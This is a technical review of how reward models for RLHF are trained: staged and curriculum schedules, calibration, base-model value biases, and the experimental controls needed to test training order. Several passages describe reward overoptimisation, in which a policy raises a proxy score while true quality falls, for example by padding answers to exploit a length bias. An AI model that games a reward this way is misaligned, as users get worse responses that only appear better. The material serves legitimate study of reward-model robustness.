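# Staged and curriculum training of reward models: effects on learned features, calibration and robustness

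## How a reward model is trained and how it fails

A reward model gives a numerical score to a response written by a language model. Developers train it on judgements about which of two responses is better, then use its scores to improve the language model. This technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. It suits tasks such as summarising an article, where nobody can write a formula for quality but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. Asking people to judge every response during training would cost too much, so the reward model scores the responses instead.

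Training usually runs in stages. A developer starts from a base model, which is a language model already pretrained on a large body of text. Some developers then add a long stage of training on cheap comparisons, such as votes on internet forums, and finish with a much smaller set of careful judgements. Some also sort the examples from easy to hard. Extra stages often add data, so it is difficult to tell whether the order of the data had any effect.

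### From comparisons to scores

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues asked paid labellers to pick the better of two summaries of the same Reddit post. They collected 64,832 of these comparisons, each with a prompt (here the post), a preferred response and a rejected one. To build the reward model, they took a language model that could already write summaries and added a single linear layer, with random initial weights, that outputs one number.

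Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, write this score as r(x, y) = Wᵀh(x, y), where x is the prompt, y is the response, and h is the last vector of activations the network computes for the pair. W holds the weights of the new layer, typically only a few thousand numbers. Training on comparisons also adjusts the network underneath, but it starts from the features that earlier training produced, which is the basic reason to think earlier stages could matter.

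Nobody can check a single score against a comparison. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking items that people have compared in pairs, turns two scores into a probability:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = sigmoid(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where sigmoid(m) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ)

The training loss is −log P, averaged over all comparisons, where P is the probability the model assigns to the judge's choice. Suppose a reward model gives one response 3.5 and the other 1.5. The margin (the difference between the scores) is 2, and sigmoid(2) is about 0.88, so the model assigns an 88% chance that a judge prefers the first response. If the judge did prefer it, the loss is 0.13. If the judge chose the other one, the loss is 2.13, and the gradient with respect to the margin is about seven times as large, because its size is 1 − P (0.88 against 0.12). The model therefore learns little from comparisons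 it already gets right by a wide margin, and the ones it gets wrong dominate training, whether they are difficult or mislabelled.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change the result. Stiennon and colleagues set the zero point by shifting their scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero.

Developers mostly use the finished reward model for best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, leaving the language model unchanged. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights of the policy, the language model whose responses are scored, so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted the penalty β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] from the score, where π is the current policy and π₀ is the one they started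 from. On average, this penalty is β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures, in units called nats, how far the policy's distribution of responses has moved from that of π₀. The penalty keeps the policy's responses close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

### Reward models that write a verdict

A scalar reward model, the kind just described, reads one response and outputs a number. A generative reward model is a language model that reads both responses along with an instruction to compare them, and writes its answer as text. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) compare the two in *GRAM*. Their generative model predicts a single token, "A" or "B", and its loss is the negative log-probability of the correct letter. To score a single response, they have the language model write a reference response, present the pair in both orders, and average the probability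 that the response being scored wins.

Scalar and generative reward models can be trained with similar losses. With label smoothing, which moves a small share ε of the target probability onto the wrong letter, the *GRAM* loss equals the Bradley-Terry loss plus ε times the margin between the two letters' raw outputs. The extra term discourages very large margins. In a preliminary test where both models were trained on the same data, the scalar model was more accurate on held-out examples from that dataset, but the generative model was more accurate on examples from a different source (out-of-distribution examples).

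Many generative reward models now write out their reasoning before the verdict, which makes it harder to get the graded score that reinforcement learning needs. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, trained a scalar and a generative reward model on identical preference data. The generative model was much better at ranking responses, but it lost most of its lead when its token probabilities were used as rewards. They attribute this to the reasoning step, after which the probability of the verdict token often collapses and no longer tracks how much better one response is. They instead reward each response by the number of rivals it beats, which raised the trained policy's score on AlpacaEval2, a chat benchmark, from 35.8% to 41.3%.

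### What a good reward model has to get right

Reward models are usually evaluated by accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which the preferred response gets the higher score. Accuracy doesn't show which features of a response produced the score. A reward model can do well on its test set by relying on a shortcut feature, a property that correlates with preference in the training data but isn't the reason for it. Length is a familiar example, and Stiennon and colleagues found that their model was biased towards longer summaries.

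Accuracy also does not measure calibration, the agreement between the probabilities implied by the scores and how often people choose each response. If the model is calibrated, people should prefer the higher-scored response in about 88% of comparisons where the scores differ by 2. Doubling every score would not change any rankings or best-of-n choices, but it would raise the predicted probability for those comparisons from 88% to 98%. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, doubling the scores has the same effect as halving the penalty.

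Once a policy starts training, the reward model's most important property is resistance to optimisation. A reward model may score ordinary responses accurately and still give high scores to strange ones that no labeller saw. Optimisation tends to find these responses because it searches for high scores.

### Overoptimisation

Overoptimisation occurs when a policy's reward model score keeps rising while the true quality of its responses falls. Stiennon and colleagues observed this when they trained a series of policies against an early version of their reward model, with progressively weaker penalties, and asked labellers to compare the results with the reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, human preference fell below what the reward model predicted, and under the strongest optimisation the model's scores were negatively correlated with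 human preference.

Mapping the whole curve with human labels would have been very expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters instead. They treated its score as true quality and used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score, which the optimisation never used. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

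Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they found that two simple curves fit the gold score:

- best-of-n sampling: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α governs the early gain in gold score, and β governs the later loss. Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fit when they tested it at n = 60,000. Larger proxy reward models gave better gold scores.

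Two smaller results from the same study bear directly on staged training. Proxy reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Four passes over the same comparisons gave no better gold score than one pass, but one pass over four times as many comparisons gave a clearly better score, so in that setting the benefit came from new data rather than additional training steps.

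For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence from the starting policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, a formula Gao and colleagues took from Stiennon and colleagues. If all possible responses are ranked by score from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest), best-of-n multiplies the probability of a response at rank u by nuⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average logarithm of that factor over the winning responses, which equals log n + (n − 1) times the average of log u. For the best of n draws, the average of log u is −1/n, which gives the formula. The divergence is about 4.5 nats at n = 244 and only about 10 at n = 60,000, so a huge increase in sampling produces only a modest move away from the starting policy.

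The formula gives only an upper bound on the KL divergence. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model with two equally likely outputs, where the true divergence can never exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n becomes. The paper also proves that the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the likeliest single response. The formula is therefore safe to use for paragraphs of text, where δ is tiny, but it can be badly wrong for one-word answers. A given divergence also means different things for best-of-n and reinforcement learning, because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produces far more KL divergence for a similar change in score.

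The 2022 proxies were small by present standards, but researchers still use the design. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) ran reinforcement learning with a KL penalty against current open models and averaged two 8-billion-parameter gold models. Between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy score was not matched by a gain in gold score, but gold score levelled off rather than collapsing. They attribute this to the penalty, which fits the earlier finding by Gao and colleagues that a KL penalty acts much like stopping the run early. The experiment also showed that proxies with equal held-out accuracy can fail differently. Two proxies with the same preference data pool and the same accuracy (79.8%), but different base models, produced opposite faults in the policies trained against them. One policy invented details about things that do not exist, while the other left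 factual questions unanswered.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. Peak gold score grew slowly, roughly in line with the square root of log M, which rises only from about 2.5 to 3.6 over that 500-fold increase in data. Their theory also implies that the KL divergence a policy can usefully reach grows only with log M. A large, cheap stage should therefore bring some benefit from its size alone, with diminishing returns, and this benefit should be accounted for before crediting any gain to the stage's place in the sequence.

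Gao and colleagues guessed that two proxy reward models with equal validation loss would withstand optimisation equally well, and reported weak evidence for it. If that were generally true, a training schedule could affect robustness to optimisation only by changing validation loss. Later work makes it doubtful. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) used creative writing to compare generative reward models that reason before answering with ones that answer at once. The reasoning models agreed more often with a 32-billion-parameter gold evaluator on fixed pairs of stories, but in seven of eight matched settings the answer-only models produced the policy with the higher peak quality. Partly trained reasoning models could also produce better policies than later, more accurate versions of themselves. These results show that a reward model with higher accuracy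 on a fixed test set can produce a worse policy. They do not show that reasoning is harmful, because the two groups also differed in training objective and a limited follow-up with another judge was inconclusive.

### The stages, and what people mean by a schedule

A practitioner who used every option would meet the stages in this order.

| Stage | Training data | What the model learns to produce |
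|---|---|---|
| Language-model training | General text, then example answers | The next token |
| Response pretraining (optional) | Prompts and responses without preference labels | The responses |
| Preference pretraining (optional) | Millions of cheap comparisons, such as forum votes | A score or verdict |
| Preference fine-tuning | Curated comparisons, from one dataset or several in turn | A score or verdict |
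| Retraining (optional) | New comparisons between the current policy's responses | A score or verdict |

People use the word "schedule" for different kinds of change in reward model training. One is a change of objective. *GRAM* first trained its model to write pairs of responses to a prompt and then to say which was better, using the same collection of examples for both stages. Another is a change of data source under a constant objective. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used the Bradley-Terry loss throughout. It first trained on about 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, taking the answer with more net votes as preferred, and then fine-tuned on separate preference datasets of 7,000 to 800,000 examples, one of them labelled by trained annotators.

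In its narrowest sense, which includes curriculum learning, staged training changes only the order of the comparisons within one dataset and keeps the comparisons and the loss fixed. *Curriculum Learning* (Bengio, Louradour and colleagues, 2009) named the practice and defined a curriculum as a series of training distributions that begins with weight on easy examples and ends with the full target set. In one of its experiments, a network trained on squares, circles and equilateral triangles before general rectangles, ellipses and triangles made fewer errors on the general shapes than a network trained on both sets mixed together.

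Changing the objective or the data source usually changes what the model learns from, and often the amount of data, so an improvement after such a change is weak evidence about the effect of training order. Reordering a single dataset avoids this problem, as long as both training runs use every comparison equally often.

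## Why the order of training data can matter, and how to test that it does

Reordering the same comparisons changes the finished reward model only if the final weights depend on the path training took. They may not if a developer freezes the base model and trains only the final linear layer. The Bradley-Terry loss is then convex in that layer's weights, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. If the loss has a unique minimum, gradient descent with a small enough step size reaches it from any starting point. An earlier stage changes only the starting point, so it doesn't affect the final weights as long as the last stage uses all the comparisons together and runs until the weights stop changing.

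Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Free-Recipe Limit*, give three broader conditions under which order does not matter: training continues until nothing changes, the datasets never contradict each other, and the model has room to learn one thing without losing another. For a linear model that meets these conditions, they prove that the effect of order disappears as the data come to cover every feature direction that matters at test time. Reward model training rarely meets any of them, because developers usually stop after a pass or two, judges disagree, and updating the whole network makes the loss non-convex.

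### A two-feature example

Incomplete coverage alone is enough to make order matter, even in a very small model. Imagine a reward model that scores a response as w₁ × length + w₂ × correctness. In dataset A, the preferred response is always correct and one unit longer than the rejected one, so the difference between their features is d = (1, 1). In dataset B, the two responses have the same length and only correctness separates them, so d = (0, 1). Both weights start at zero, and each stage takes five gradient steps of size 1 on its whole dataset. Each step is

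w ← w + (1 − P)d, where P = sigmoid(w · d)

P is again the probability of the preferred response. A pooled run adds the updates from A and B at every step, so it takes five steps rather than ten but still uses each dataset five times. The table gives the weights on length and correctness after each step.

| Step | A then B | B then A | A and B together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0, 0.50 | 0.50, 1.00 |
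| 2 | 0.77, 0.77 | 0, 0.88 | 0.68, 1.45 |
| 3 | 0.95, 0.95 | 0, 1.17 | 0.79, 1.75 |
| 4 | 1.08, 1.08 | 0, 1.41 | 0.86, 1.97 |
| 5 | 1.18, 1.18 | 0, 1.60 | 0.92, 2.15 |
| 6 | 1.18, 1.42 | 0.17, 1.77 | |
| 7 | 1.18, 1.61 | 0.29, 1.90 | |
| 8 | 1.18, 1.78 | 0.39, 2.00 | |
| 9 | 1.18, 1.92 | 0.48, 2.08 | |
| 10 | 1.18, 2.05 | 0.55, 2.15 | |

When A comes first, the data doesn't separate length from correctness, so both weights grow to 1.18. B then raises the weight on correctness but leaves the weight on length unchanged, however long it runs, because its responses have equal lengths and the length entry of d is therefore zero. Removing the length weight would require comparisons in which length varies separately from correctness, or a penalty that pulls all weights towards zero.

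When the model trains on B first, correctness already produces a margin of 1.60 when training on A begins. The model therefore gives A's preferred responses a probability of 83%, so the first step on A adds only 0.17 to the length weight, compared with 0.50 in an untrained model.

All three models rank every training comparison correctly and give almost equal weight to correctness, so their accuracy on data like A and B would be the same. But when two responses are both correct and one is a unit longer, the models prefer the longer one with probability 77% (A then B), 71% (pooled) and 63% (B then A). A wrong answer scores as well as a correct one if it is 1.7 units longer under the first model, 2.3 under the second and 3.9 under the third. The first model would therefore be the easiest for a policy to exploit by learning to pad its answers.

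Much longer pooled training would eventually make length unimportant, but slowly. These datasets contain no contradictions, so larger weights always lower the loss and no finite setting minimises it. Jung, Cho and Yun (2025), in *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Continual Linear Classification*, cite a 2018 result by Soudry and colleagues that in this situation the weights grow without limit, but their direction converges to the one that maximises the smallest margin for weights of a given overall size. Here that direction is (0, 1), which ignores length. After 1,000 pooled steps the weights are about 1.9 for length and 7.1 for correctness, so the length weight has fallen from 43% of the correctness weight to about 27%. The length weight itself keeps growing, roughly as the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of steps, but the correctness weight grows faster, as the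 logarithm. Jung and colleagues also prove that, for almost all datasets of this kind, repeatedly alternating between the stages leads to the same direction as pooled training.

Real judges make mistakes, so the loss has a minimum. Suppose they pick the worse response in 10% of the comparisons in each dataset. The pooled loss is then lowest when the model gives the better response a probability of 90% in both kinds of comparison. This requires a margin of 2.20 on each, which only weights of 0 for length and 2.20 for correctness produce. Pooled training reaches these weights from any start, but separate stages may not, even if each runs to convergence. Training on A and then B ends with weights of 1.10 for length and 2.20 for correctness, while training on B and then A ends with 0 and 2.20. The A-then-B model is badly calibrated on A's comparisons, because it gives the better response a probability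 of 96% when judges pick it 90% of the time.

*Continual Learning in Linear Classification on Separable Data* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2023) shows that this pattern is general for weakly regularised linear models trained on data without contradictions. Each stage moves the weights the shortest distance needed to satisfy the current dataset and leaves them unchanged in every other direction. A final stage on clean data therefore corrects a shortcut only if the clean data contain comparisons where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

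### Learning rates and forgetting

A falling learning rate makes the order matter more. Each update is the gradient multiplied by the learning rate, so data that arrive late in a decaying schedule have less influence. In the example, with the full learning rate in both stages, the length weight ends at 58% of the correctness weight with A first and 26% with B first. If the second stage used a tenth of that learning rate, the figures would be 91% and 5%.

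Language-model pretraining shows the same interaction on a large scale. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 30 billion tokens, either shuffled or sorted from lowest to highest quality. With a constant learning rate and an average of the last few checkpoints, sorting raised the mean benchmark score from 49.9 to 51.0. A standard schedule holds the rate steady and then cuts it almost to zero, so the model could hardly learn from the best text, which came last. Under that schedule, sorted data gave a mean score of 50.3 and shuffled data 50.6.

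*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) found that the better data order reversed when the learning-rate schedule changed. Each of more than 250 runs added a fixed amount of mathematical text to the training of a model already trained on web text. When the learning rate fell throughout, the model reached a lower loss on mathematics if the new text came early, mixed with web text, but when the rate was constant, it did better if all the mathematics came at the end. The best results came from keeping the rate high when the new text arrived and lowering it only over the last 10% to 40% of the remaining steps. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) similarly found that the best time for high-quality data can be well before the end of training. A developer who reports that one order of preference data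 beat another has therefore tested order together with a learning-rate schedule, not order alone.

The length weight survived, but a later stage can also make a model forget what an earlier one taught. Chen and colleagues measured this forgetting in 761 fine-tuning runs on competition mathematics, with base models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Mixing two skills together beat teaching one after the other by 4.8 percentage points, and 76% of that gap came from losing the skill taught first. Testing only the second skill would have missed most of the gap. In the same reward model, a second stage may erase useful knowledge from the first and leave a shortcut untouched.

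Chen and colleagues also tested the effect of order when datasets conflict. They split a pool of problems at random and wrote the answers to each half in a different but equally correct format. Training on the halves one after the other instead of mixed barely changed how many problems the model solved, but it changed the share of answers in one of the formats by 27 percentage points in one pool and 44 in another, compared with 0.5 when both halves used the same format. Marking the format in the input during training removed the effect. None of these runs trained a reward model, but preference datasets often come from judges with different guidelines on length, tone and the like, so the last dataset could plausibly determine which style a reward model favors with little change in its accuracy.

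### What experiments on curricula found

Direct tests of easy-to-hard ordering have mostly found little benefit. In *When Do Curricula Work?*, Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020) trained more than 25,000 image classifiers. Their curricula began with a small subset of the images and gradually added the rest, either easiest first, hardest first or in random order. They tested each order with 180 schedules for adding images and ran each combination with three seeds. No order significantly beat ordinary shuffled training. Many schedules looked better than the average shuffled run, but the advantage disappeared when the comparison was with the best of an equal number of shuffled runs.

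Easy-first ordering did help when training was very short (352 or 1,760 steps, against 35,200 in the main experiment) and when the researchers scrambled between 20% and 80% of the labels. Reward model training is also short and its labels are noisy, so these exceptions may be more relevant than the main result. At 20% and 60% noise, though, the best schedules in effect left out the mislabelled images throughout training, which is data selection, so the noise result is weaker evidence about order than it seems. The classifiers also started from random weights, whereas a reward model starts from a pretrained language model.

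Some reported gains from curricula have turned out to be learning-rate effects. In *Curriculum Learning with Adam*, Weber, Jumelet and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa to recognise paraphrases. When the learning rate was too low, accuracy after 750 steps was 77.8% with shuffled training and 84.2% with a curriculum based on each example's loss. With a well-chosen rate, shuffled training reached 87.6% at the same point and the curriculum only 79.5%. By the end of training, both had reached about 90%.

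Weber and colleagues traced the effect to Adam, the usual optimiser for language models. Adam divides a running average of recent gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares, and the second average decays much more slowly. If gradients grow during training, the first average rises sooner and the updates become larger, as they would with a higher learning rate. A curriculum can cause this growth by accident. When Weber and colleagues made the two averages decay at the same rate, the curriculum's advantage disappeared. In a related experiment, they took a learned curriculum that weights each example separately and gave every example in a batch the batch's average weight instead. The curriculum worked equally well without distinguishing between the examples in a batch.

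Theory partly explains the conflicting results. In the simplified networks studied in *An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks* (2021), either easy-first or hard-first training can perform better, depending on the settings. When hard-first training performs better, it is a sign that the settings were poorly chosen. Curricula helped these networks only when most of the input was irrelevant to the task. Preference data may fit this condition, since most differences between two responses have nothing to do with why a judge preferred one.

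### Intermediate tasks and warm starts

Adding a stage usually does more than reordering one. Phang, Févry and Bowman (2018), in *Sentence Encoders on STILTs*, inserted a large labelled task between language-model pretraining and a small target task. In one of their most successful cases, the target was RTE, a set of 2,500 examples that ask whether one sentence follows from another, and the intermediate task was MNLI, a similar dataset of 393,000 examples. The language model GPT gave these results:

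| Training after pretraining | RTE accuracy |
|---|---|
| RTE only | 54.2% |
| MNLI, then RTE | 70.4% |
| MNLI and RTE mixed | 68.6% |
| MNLI and RTE mixed, then RTE | 67.5% |

Almost all of the 16-point gain came from adding the MNLI data. Training on the data in sequence scored only 1.8 points higher than training on the mixture, a difference of five questions on a development set of 277. Without the mixed run, the whole gain might have seemed to come from the extra stage. With BERT, another language model, an MNLI stage lowered the score on judging whether sentences are grammatical from 62.1 to 59.8. A more consistent benefit of the extra stage was that fewer of the 20 restarts on each small task collapsed to near-random guessing.

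Later work casts doubt on the small advantage of sequence over mixture. Weller, Seppi and Gardner (2022), in *When to Use Multi-Task Learning vs Intermediate Fine-Tuning*, compared the two approaches across the GLUE language tasks. Mixing was better when the target task had fewer examples than the supporting task, and training in sequence was better when it had more. This rule held in over 92% of the cases where it applied. RTE is far smaller than MNLI, so the result from Phang and colleagues goes against the rule. If the rule carried over to reward models, a small curated preference set would work better mixed with a large cheap one than trained on after it, which is the opposite of common practice. But Weller and colleagues studied different tasks and a different type of model, so their result is a reason to test the mixture, not a prediction of which approach would do better.

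*Intermediate-Task Transfer Learning with Pretrained Models for Natural Language Understanding* (2020) found that tasks involving complex reasoning made the best intermediate stages. It also found that a model's performance on the target task correlated closely with how well it still did on tests resembling its original pretraining. Poor intermediate tasks may therefore hurt performance partly by making the model forget what it learned in pretraining.

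An early training stage can hurt the final model even when its data are good. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) trained an image classifier on a random half of its training images until it converged, then continued on the full set. It reached 51.7% accuracy on held-out images, compared with 56.2% for a classifier trained on the full set from random weights. Both fitted their training data, and the first had trained for longer. Because the first half was chosen at random, a change in the kind of data cannot explain the gap. Logistic regression, which has a convex loss, was not significantly harmed, as expected from the argument about convexity.

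Their remedy, "shrink and perturb", multiplies all the weights by a number below one and adds a little random noise before the next stage. This closed the gap, and training was still faster than starting from scratch. *Slow and Steady Wins the Race* (2024) confirmed that the gap persists with data augmentation, but narrows when augmentation is combined with regularisation and shrink and perturb.

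The harm from a warm start depends on how much data the second stage has. When Ash and Adams trained models on one image dataset and then another, a warm start often helped if the second dataset was small, but a fresh start often did better when it was larger. Fine-tuning on a few thousand curated comparisons resembles the first case, whereas repeatedly updating a reward model on a growing pool of comparisons resembles the second. The natural alternative to repeated updating is to restart from the base model rather than from random weights.

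### The controls an order claim needs

These results suggest five comparisons for anyone who thinks a particular order improved a reward model.

| Control | Other explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| The same comparisons, fully shuffled | The comparisons themselves caused the gain |
| The same comparisons in reverse order | Any sorted or staged schedule would have helped |
| Equal steps and the same learning-rate schedule | One run trained more, or at a higher rate |
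| Several seeds for every order | The winner was lucky |
| A one-stage mixture of all the data, in place of a missing stage | The extra data helped, wherever they came in training |

*What Makes a Good Curriculum?* (2025) uses much of this design for mathematical reasoning, training on the same data in random, easy-to-hard and hard-to-easy order with a fixed objective, budget and optimiser. Including the reverse order helps separate the effect of direction from the effect of staging. If easy-to-hard and hard-to-easy training both beat shuffled data, difficulty is probably not the cause. A clear difference between the two directions can still mislead if difficulty is correlated with something else. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) acknowledges that sorting its text by difficulty also sorted it by source, so the experiment could not separate their effects. Sorting preference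 data by margin could likewise separate coding questions from casual chat, and shuffling within each source would help check for this.

Comparing the orders under the same learning-rate schedule is necessary but not sufficient, because the schedule may happen to suit one of them. A fair test then searches for the best learning rate for each order, with equally large searches. If the ranking of the orders changes, the finding is about the combination of order and learning rate. Reporting results at several points in training also helps, since Chen and colleagues saw the effect of order change sign three times in a single run.

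Many studies use few random seeds. *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026) included a random order, which matched or beat the curriculum's best score at most steps, but it tested only one shuffle and so could not measure how much results vary between shuffles. *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* (Sweeney, 2026) shows that over a short stretch of training, the effect of reordering the same examples is proportional to the learning rate when the optimiser keeps a memory of past gradients, as Adam does. Without that memory, the effect is proportional to the square of the learning rate, which is much smaller. With it, the effect can be large enough for a single seed to reverse a close comparison.

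Chen and colleagues give a formula for how many runs are enough. If scores vary between seeds with standard deviation σ, k runs of each order have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 2.8σ√(2/k) at the usual 5% significance level. If a reward model's accuracy has a standard deviation of half a percentage point between seeds, three runs per order can detect a difference of 1.1 points, and detecting half a point takes 16. Picking the best of many orders makes a false positive more likely, because the winner's lead grows with the number of candidates even if they are all equally good. The largest order effect that Chen and colleagues found was 6.2 points, enough to pass their test with three seeds. When they repeated the experiment twice, the effect was +1.0 and −1.5 points.

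The mixture control matters most when the early stage is large. To show that forum votes belong at the start, and not just that they are useful, a developer would have to mix the same votes with the curated comparisons in a single stage, use each example as often as in staged training, and find that the mixture does worse than staged training.

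## Choosing the model to start from

Language-model pretraining comes first, and it is the one early stage that developers of reward models almost never move. It uses far more text than any preference dataset, and another company has usually paid for it. Most developers can't run the mixture control here, because they would have to pretrain a language model from scratch with the comparisons mixed in. Researchers have instead kept the preference data fixed, changed the base model and checked whether the finished reward models still differ. If they do, preference training did not erase all of the base model's influence.

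### Scoring every possible one-word answer

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every token (a word or piece of a word) in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Two of the models came from the same developer. The one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest score to "LOVE", and the one built on Meta's Llama to "freedom". Both gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, which Christian and colleagues attribute to the preference data, where such words appear mostly in rejected responses.

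These ten models cannot show how much of the disagreement comes from the base model. On its own, sharing a base model accounted for 27% of the variation in how closely two models' rankings agreed. When the regression also included each model's rank on RewardBench, a public test of reward model accuracy, the coefficient for the base model was 0.05, compared with 0.69 for RewardBench rank. But the effects of rank and base model are hard to separate, because the three highest-ranked models all started from Gemma 2 27B and the next six all started from Llama.

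Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested ten leading Llama- and Gemma-based models with 54 wordings of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. This time they scored words from dictionaries that psychologists use to measure values in text. One dictionary has two categories, agency words about individual goals (freedom, success, ability) and communion words about relationships (love, family, friendship).

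When the question asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. When it asked for the worst thing, both differences reversed. A model that gave "love" a high score whatever the question would not produce this reversal. The group averages differed by about 0.4 standard deviations (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43).

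Communion words outnumbered agency words among the ten highest-scoring tokens in both groups of models, but by a wider margin in Gemma-based models. Llama-based models had on average 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, while Gemma-based models had five communion words and no agency words. A second dictionary, of moral terms, gave less clear results. Gemma-based models ranked words about loyalty and sanctity higher for both the best and the worst thing, and Llama-based models did the same with words about authority. Those differences may only reflect which words a model scores highly in general.

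### The same difference in the base models

If the reward models inherited this difference, it should appear in the language models they started from. Christian and colleagues took 82 nouns from the agency and communion lists and computed the probability that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B would give each as the answer. The instruction-tuned versions, trained on example answers to follow requests, showed the same pattern as the reward models, including the reversal for "worst". The versions that had only been pretrained showed it too, so the difference arose before instruction tuning.

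They also compared the two language models by treating the difference between them as a reward. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of weight β has a known best solution:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π₀ is the starting policy and Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

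The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it doesn't affect comparisons between responses. Any two language models therefore define the reward that would turn the first into the second. With Gemma as π₀ and Llama as π, the tokens with the highest reward are those that Llama makes more likely than Gemma does.

The plain log ratio can rank junk tokens above meaningful words. A junk token whose probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion has a log ratio of 6.9, while a word that rises from 1% to 50% has only 3.9. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied the ratio by the average of the two probabilities, which reduces the junk token's score almost to zero and gives the word a score of about 1. To check the measure, they fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority. When they compared the copy with the original, those ten words had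 the highest scores.

In the comparison from Gemma to Llama, "Freedom" scored highest of 85,517 tokens and "Love" scored second lowest, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 models (1 to 70 billion parameters) with Gemma 2 models (2 to 27 billion). The gap generally grew with model size, so a larger base model is unlikely to remove it.

### How much preference training removes

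Public reward models differ in their training data and settings as well as their base models. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same comparisons, hyperparameters and Bradley-Terry loss for both. They used either about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset or subsets of 13,000 to 106,000 from the Unified Feedback dataset. Each run made two passes over its data. They saved the model every 1,000 steps and used each saved version to score the whole vocabulary.

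In the Skywork runs, the gap between the two models narrowed over the first four checkpoints as they moved towards each other, then stayed roughly constant until training ended at step 9,578. The Gemma-based model came to rate agency words such as "choice" higher and "neighbors" and "volunteers" lower, while the Llama-based model came to rate "marriages" and "families" higher and "accuracy" lower.

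Unified Feedback runs that used more data ended with smaller gaps between Llama and Gemma, and it took about 100,000 comparisons to mitigate the difference. Larger subsets also meant more training steps, which might have helped narrow the gaps. The plateau in the Skywork runs suggests that extra steps on the same comparisons would not have been enough, which fits Gao and colleagues' finding that new comparisons help more than repeated passes. However, a falling learning rate could also explain the plateau.

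A third base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B, did not follow the pattern. Reward models that started from it leaned towards communion even more than Gemma-based ones, and their gap with the Llama-based model had not narrowed at all after 106,000 comparisons in the Skywork run. The figure of 100,000 therefore comes from one pair of small models and one contrast in values, and developers shouldn't use it as a general threshold.

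The gap could persist for the same reason that the length weight does in the two-feature example. Few preference datasets include choices between freedom and love, so most comparisons would do little to change how the model ranks them. A larger dataset is more likely to contain some comparisons that would change the ranking. Christian and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Two public reward models still showed a large gap after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. Their developers had added a regulariser, an extra term in the loss that keeps the network able to generate text. It may also preserve the base model's leanings, so this result doesn't show that 630,000 comparisons would fail to close the gap under the ordinary loss.

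Several features of the experiment limit how far its results generalise. Christian and colleagues trained models with only 2 or 3 billion parameters. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Updating every weight might erase more of the base model's influence. The answers were one word long, whereas policies usually write paragraphs, although the 2025 work found similar patterns in longer sequences of tokens. They also did not train a policy against these reward models, so it is unknown how much of the difference would carry over to a policy. They cite concurrent work by Murthy and colleagues, who followed language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback and also found that differences between base models narrowed but did not disappear.

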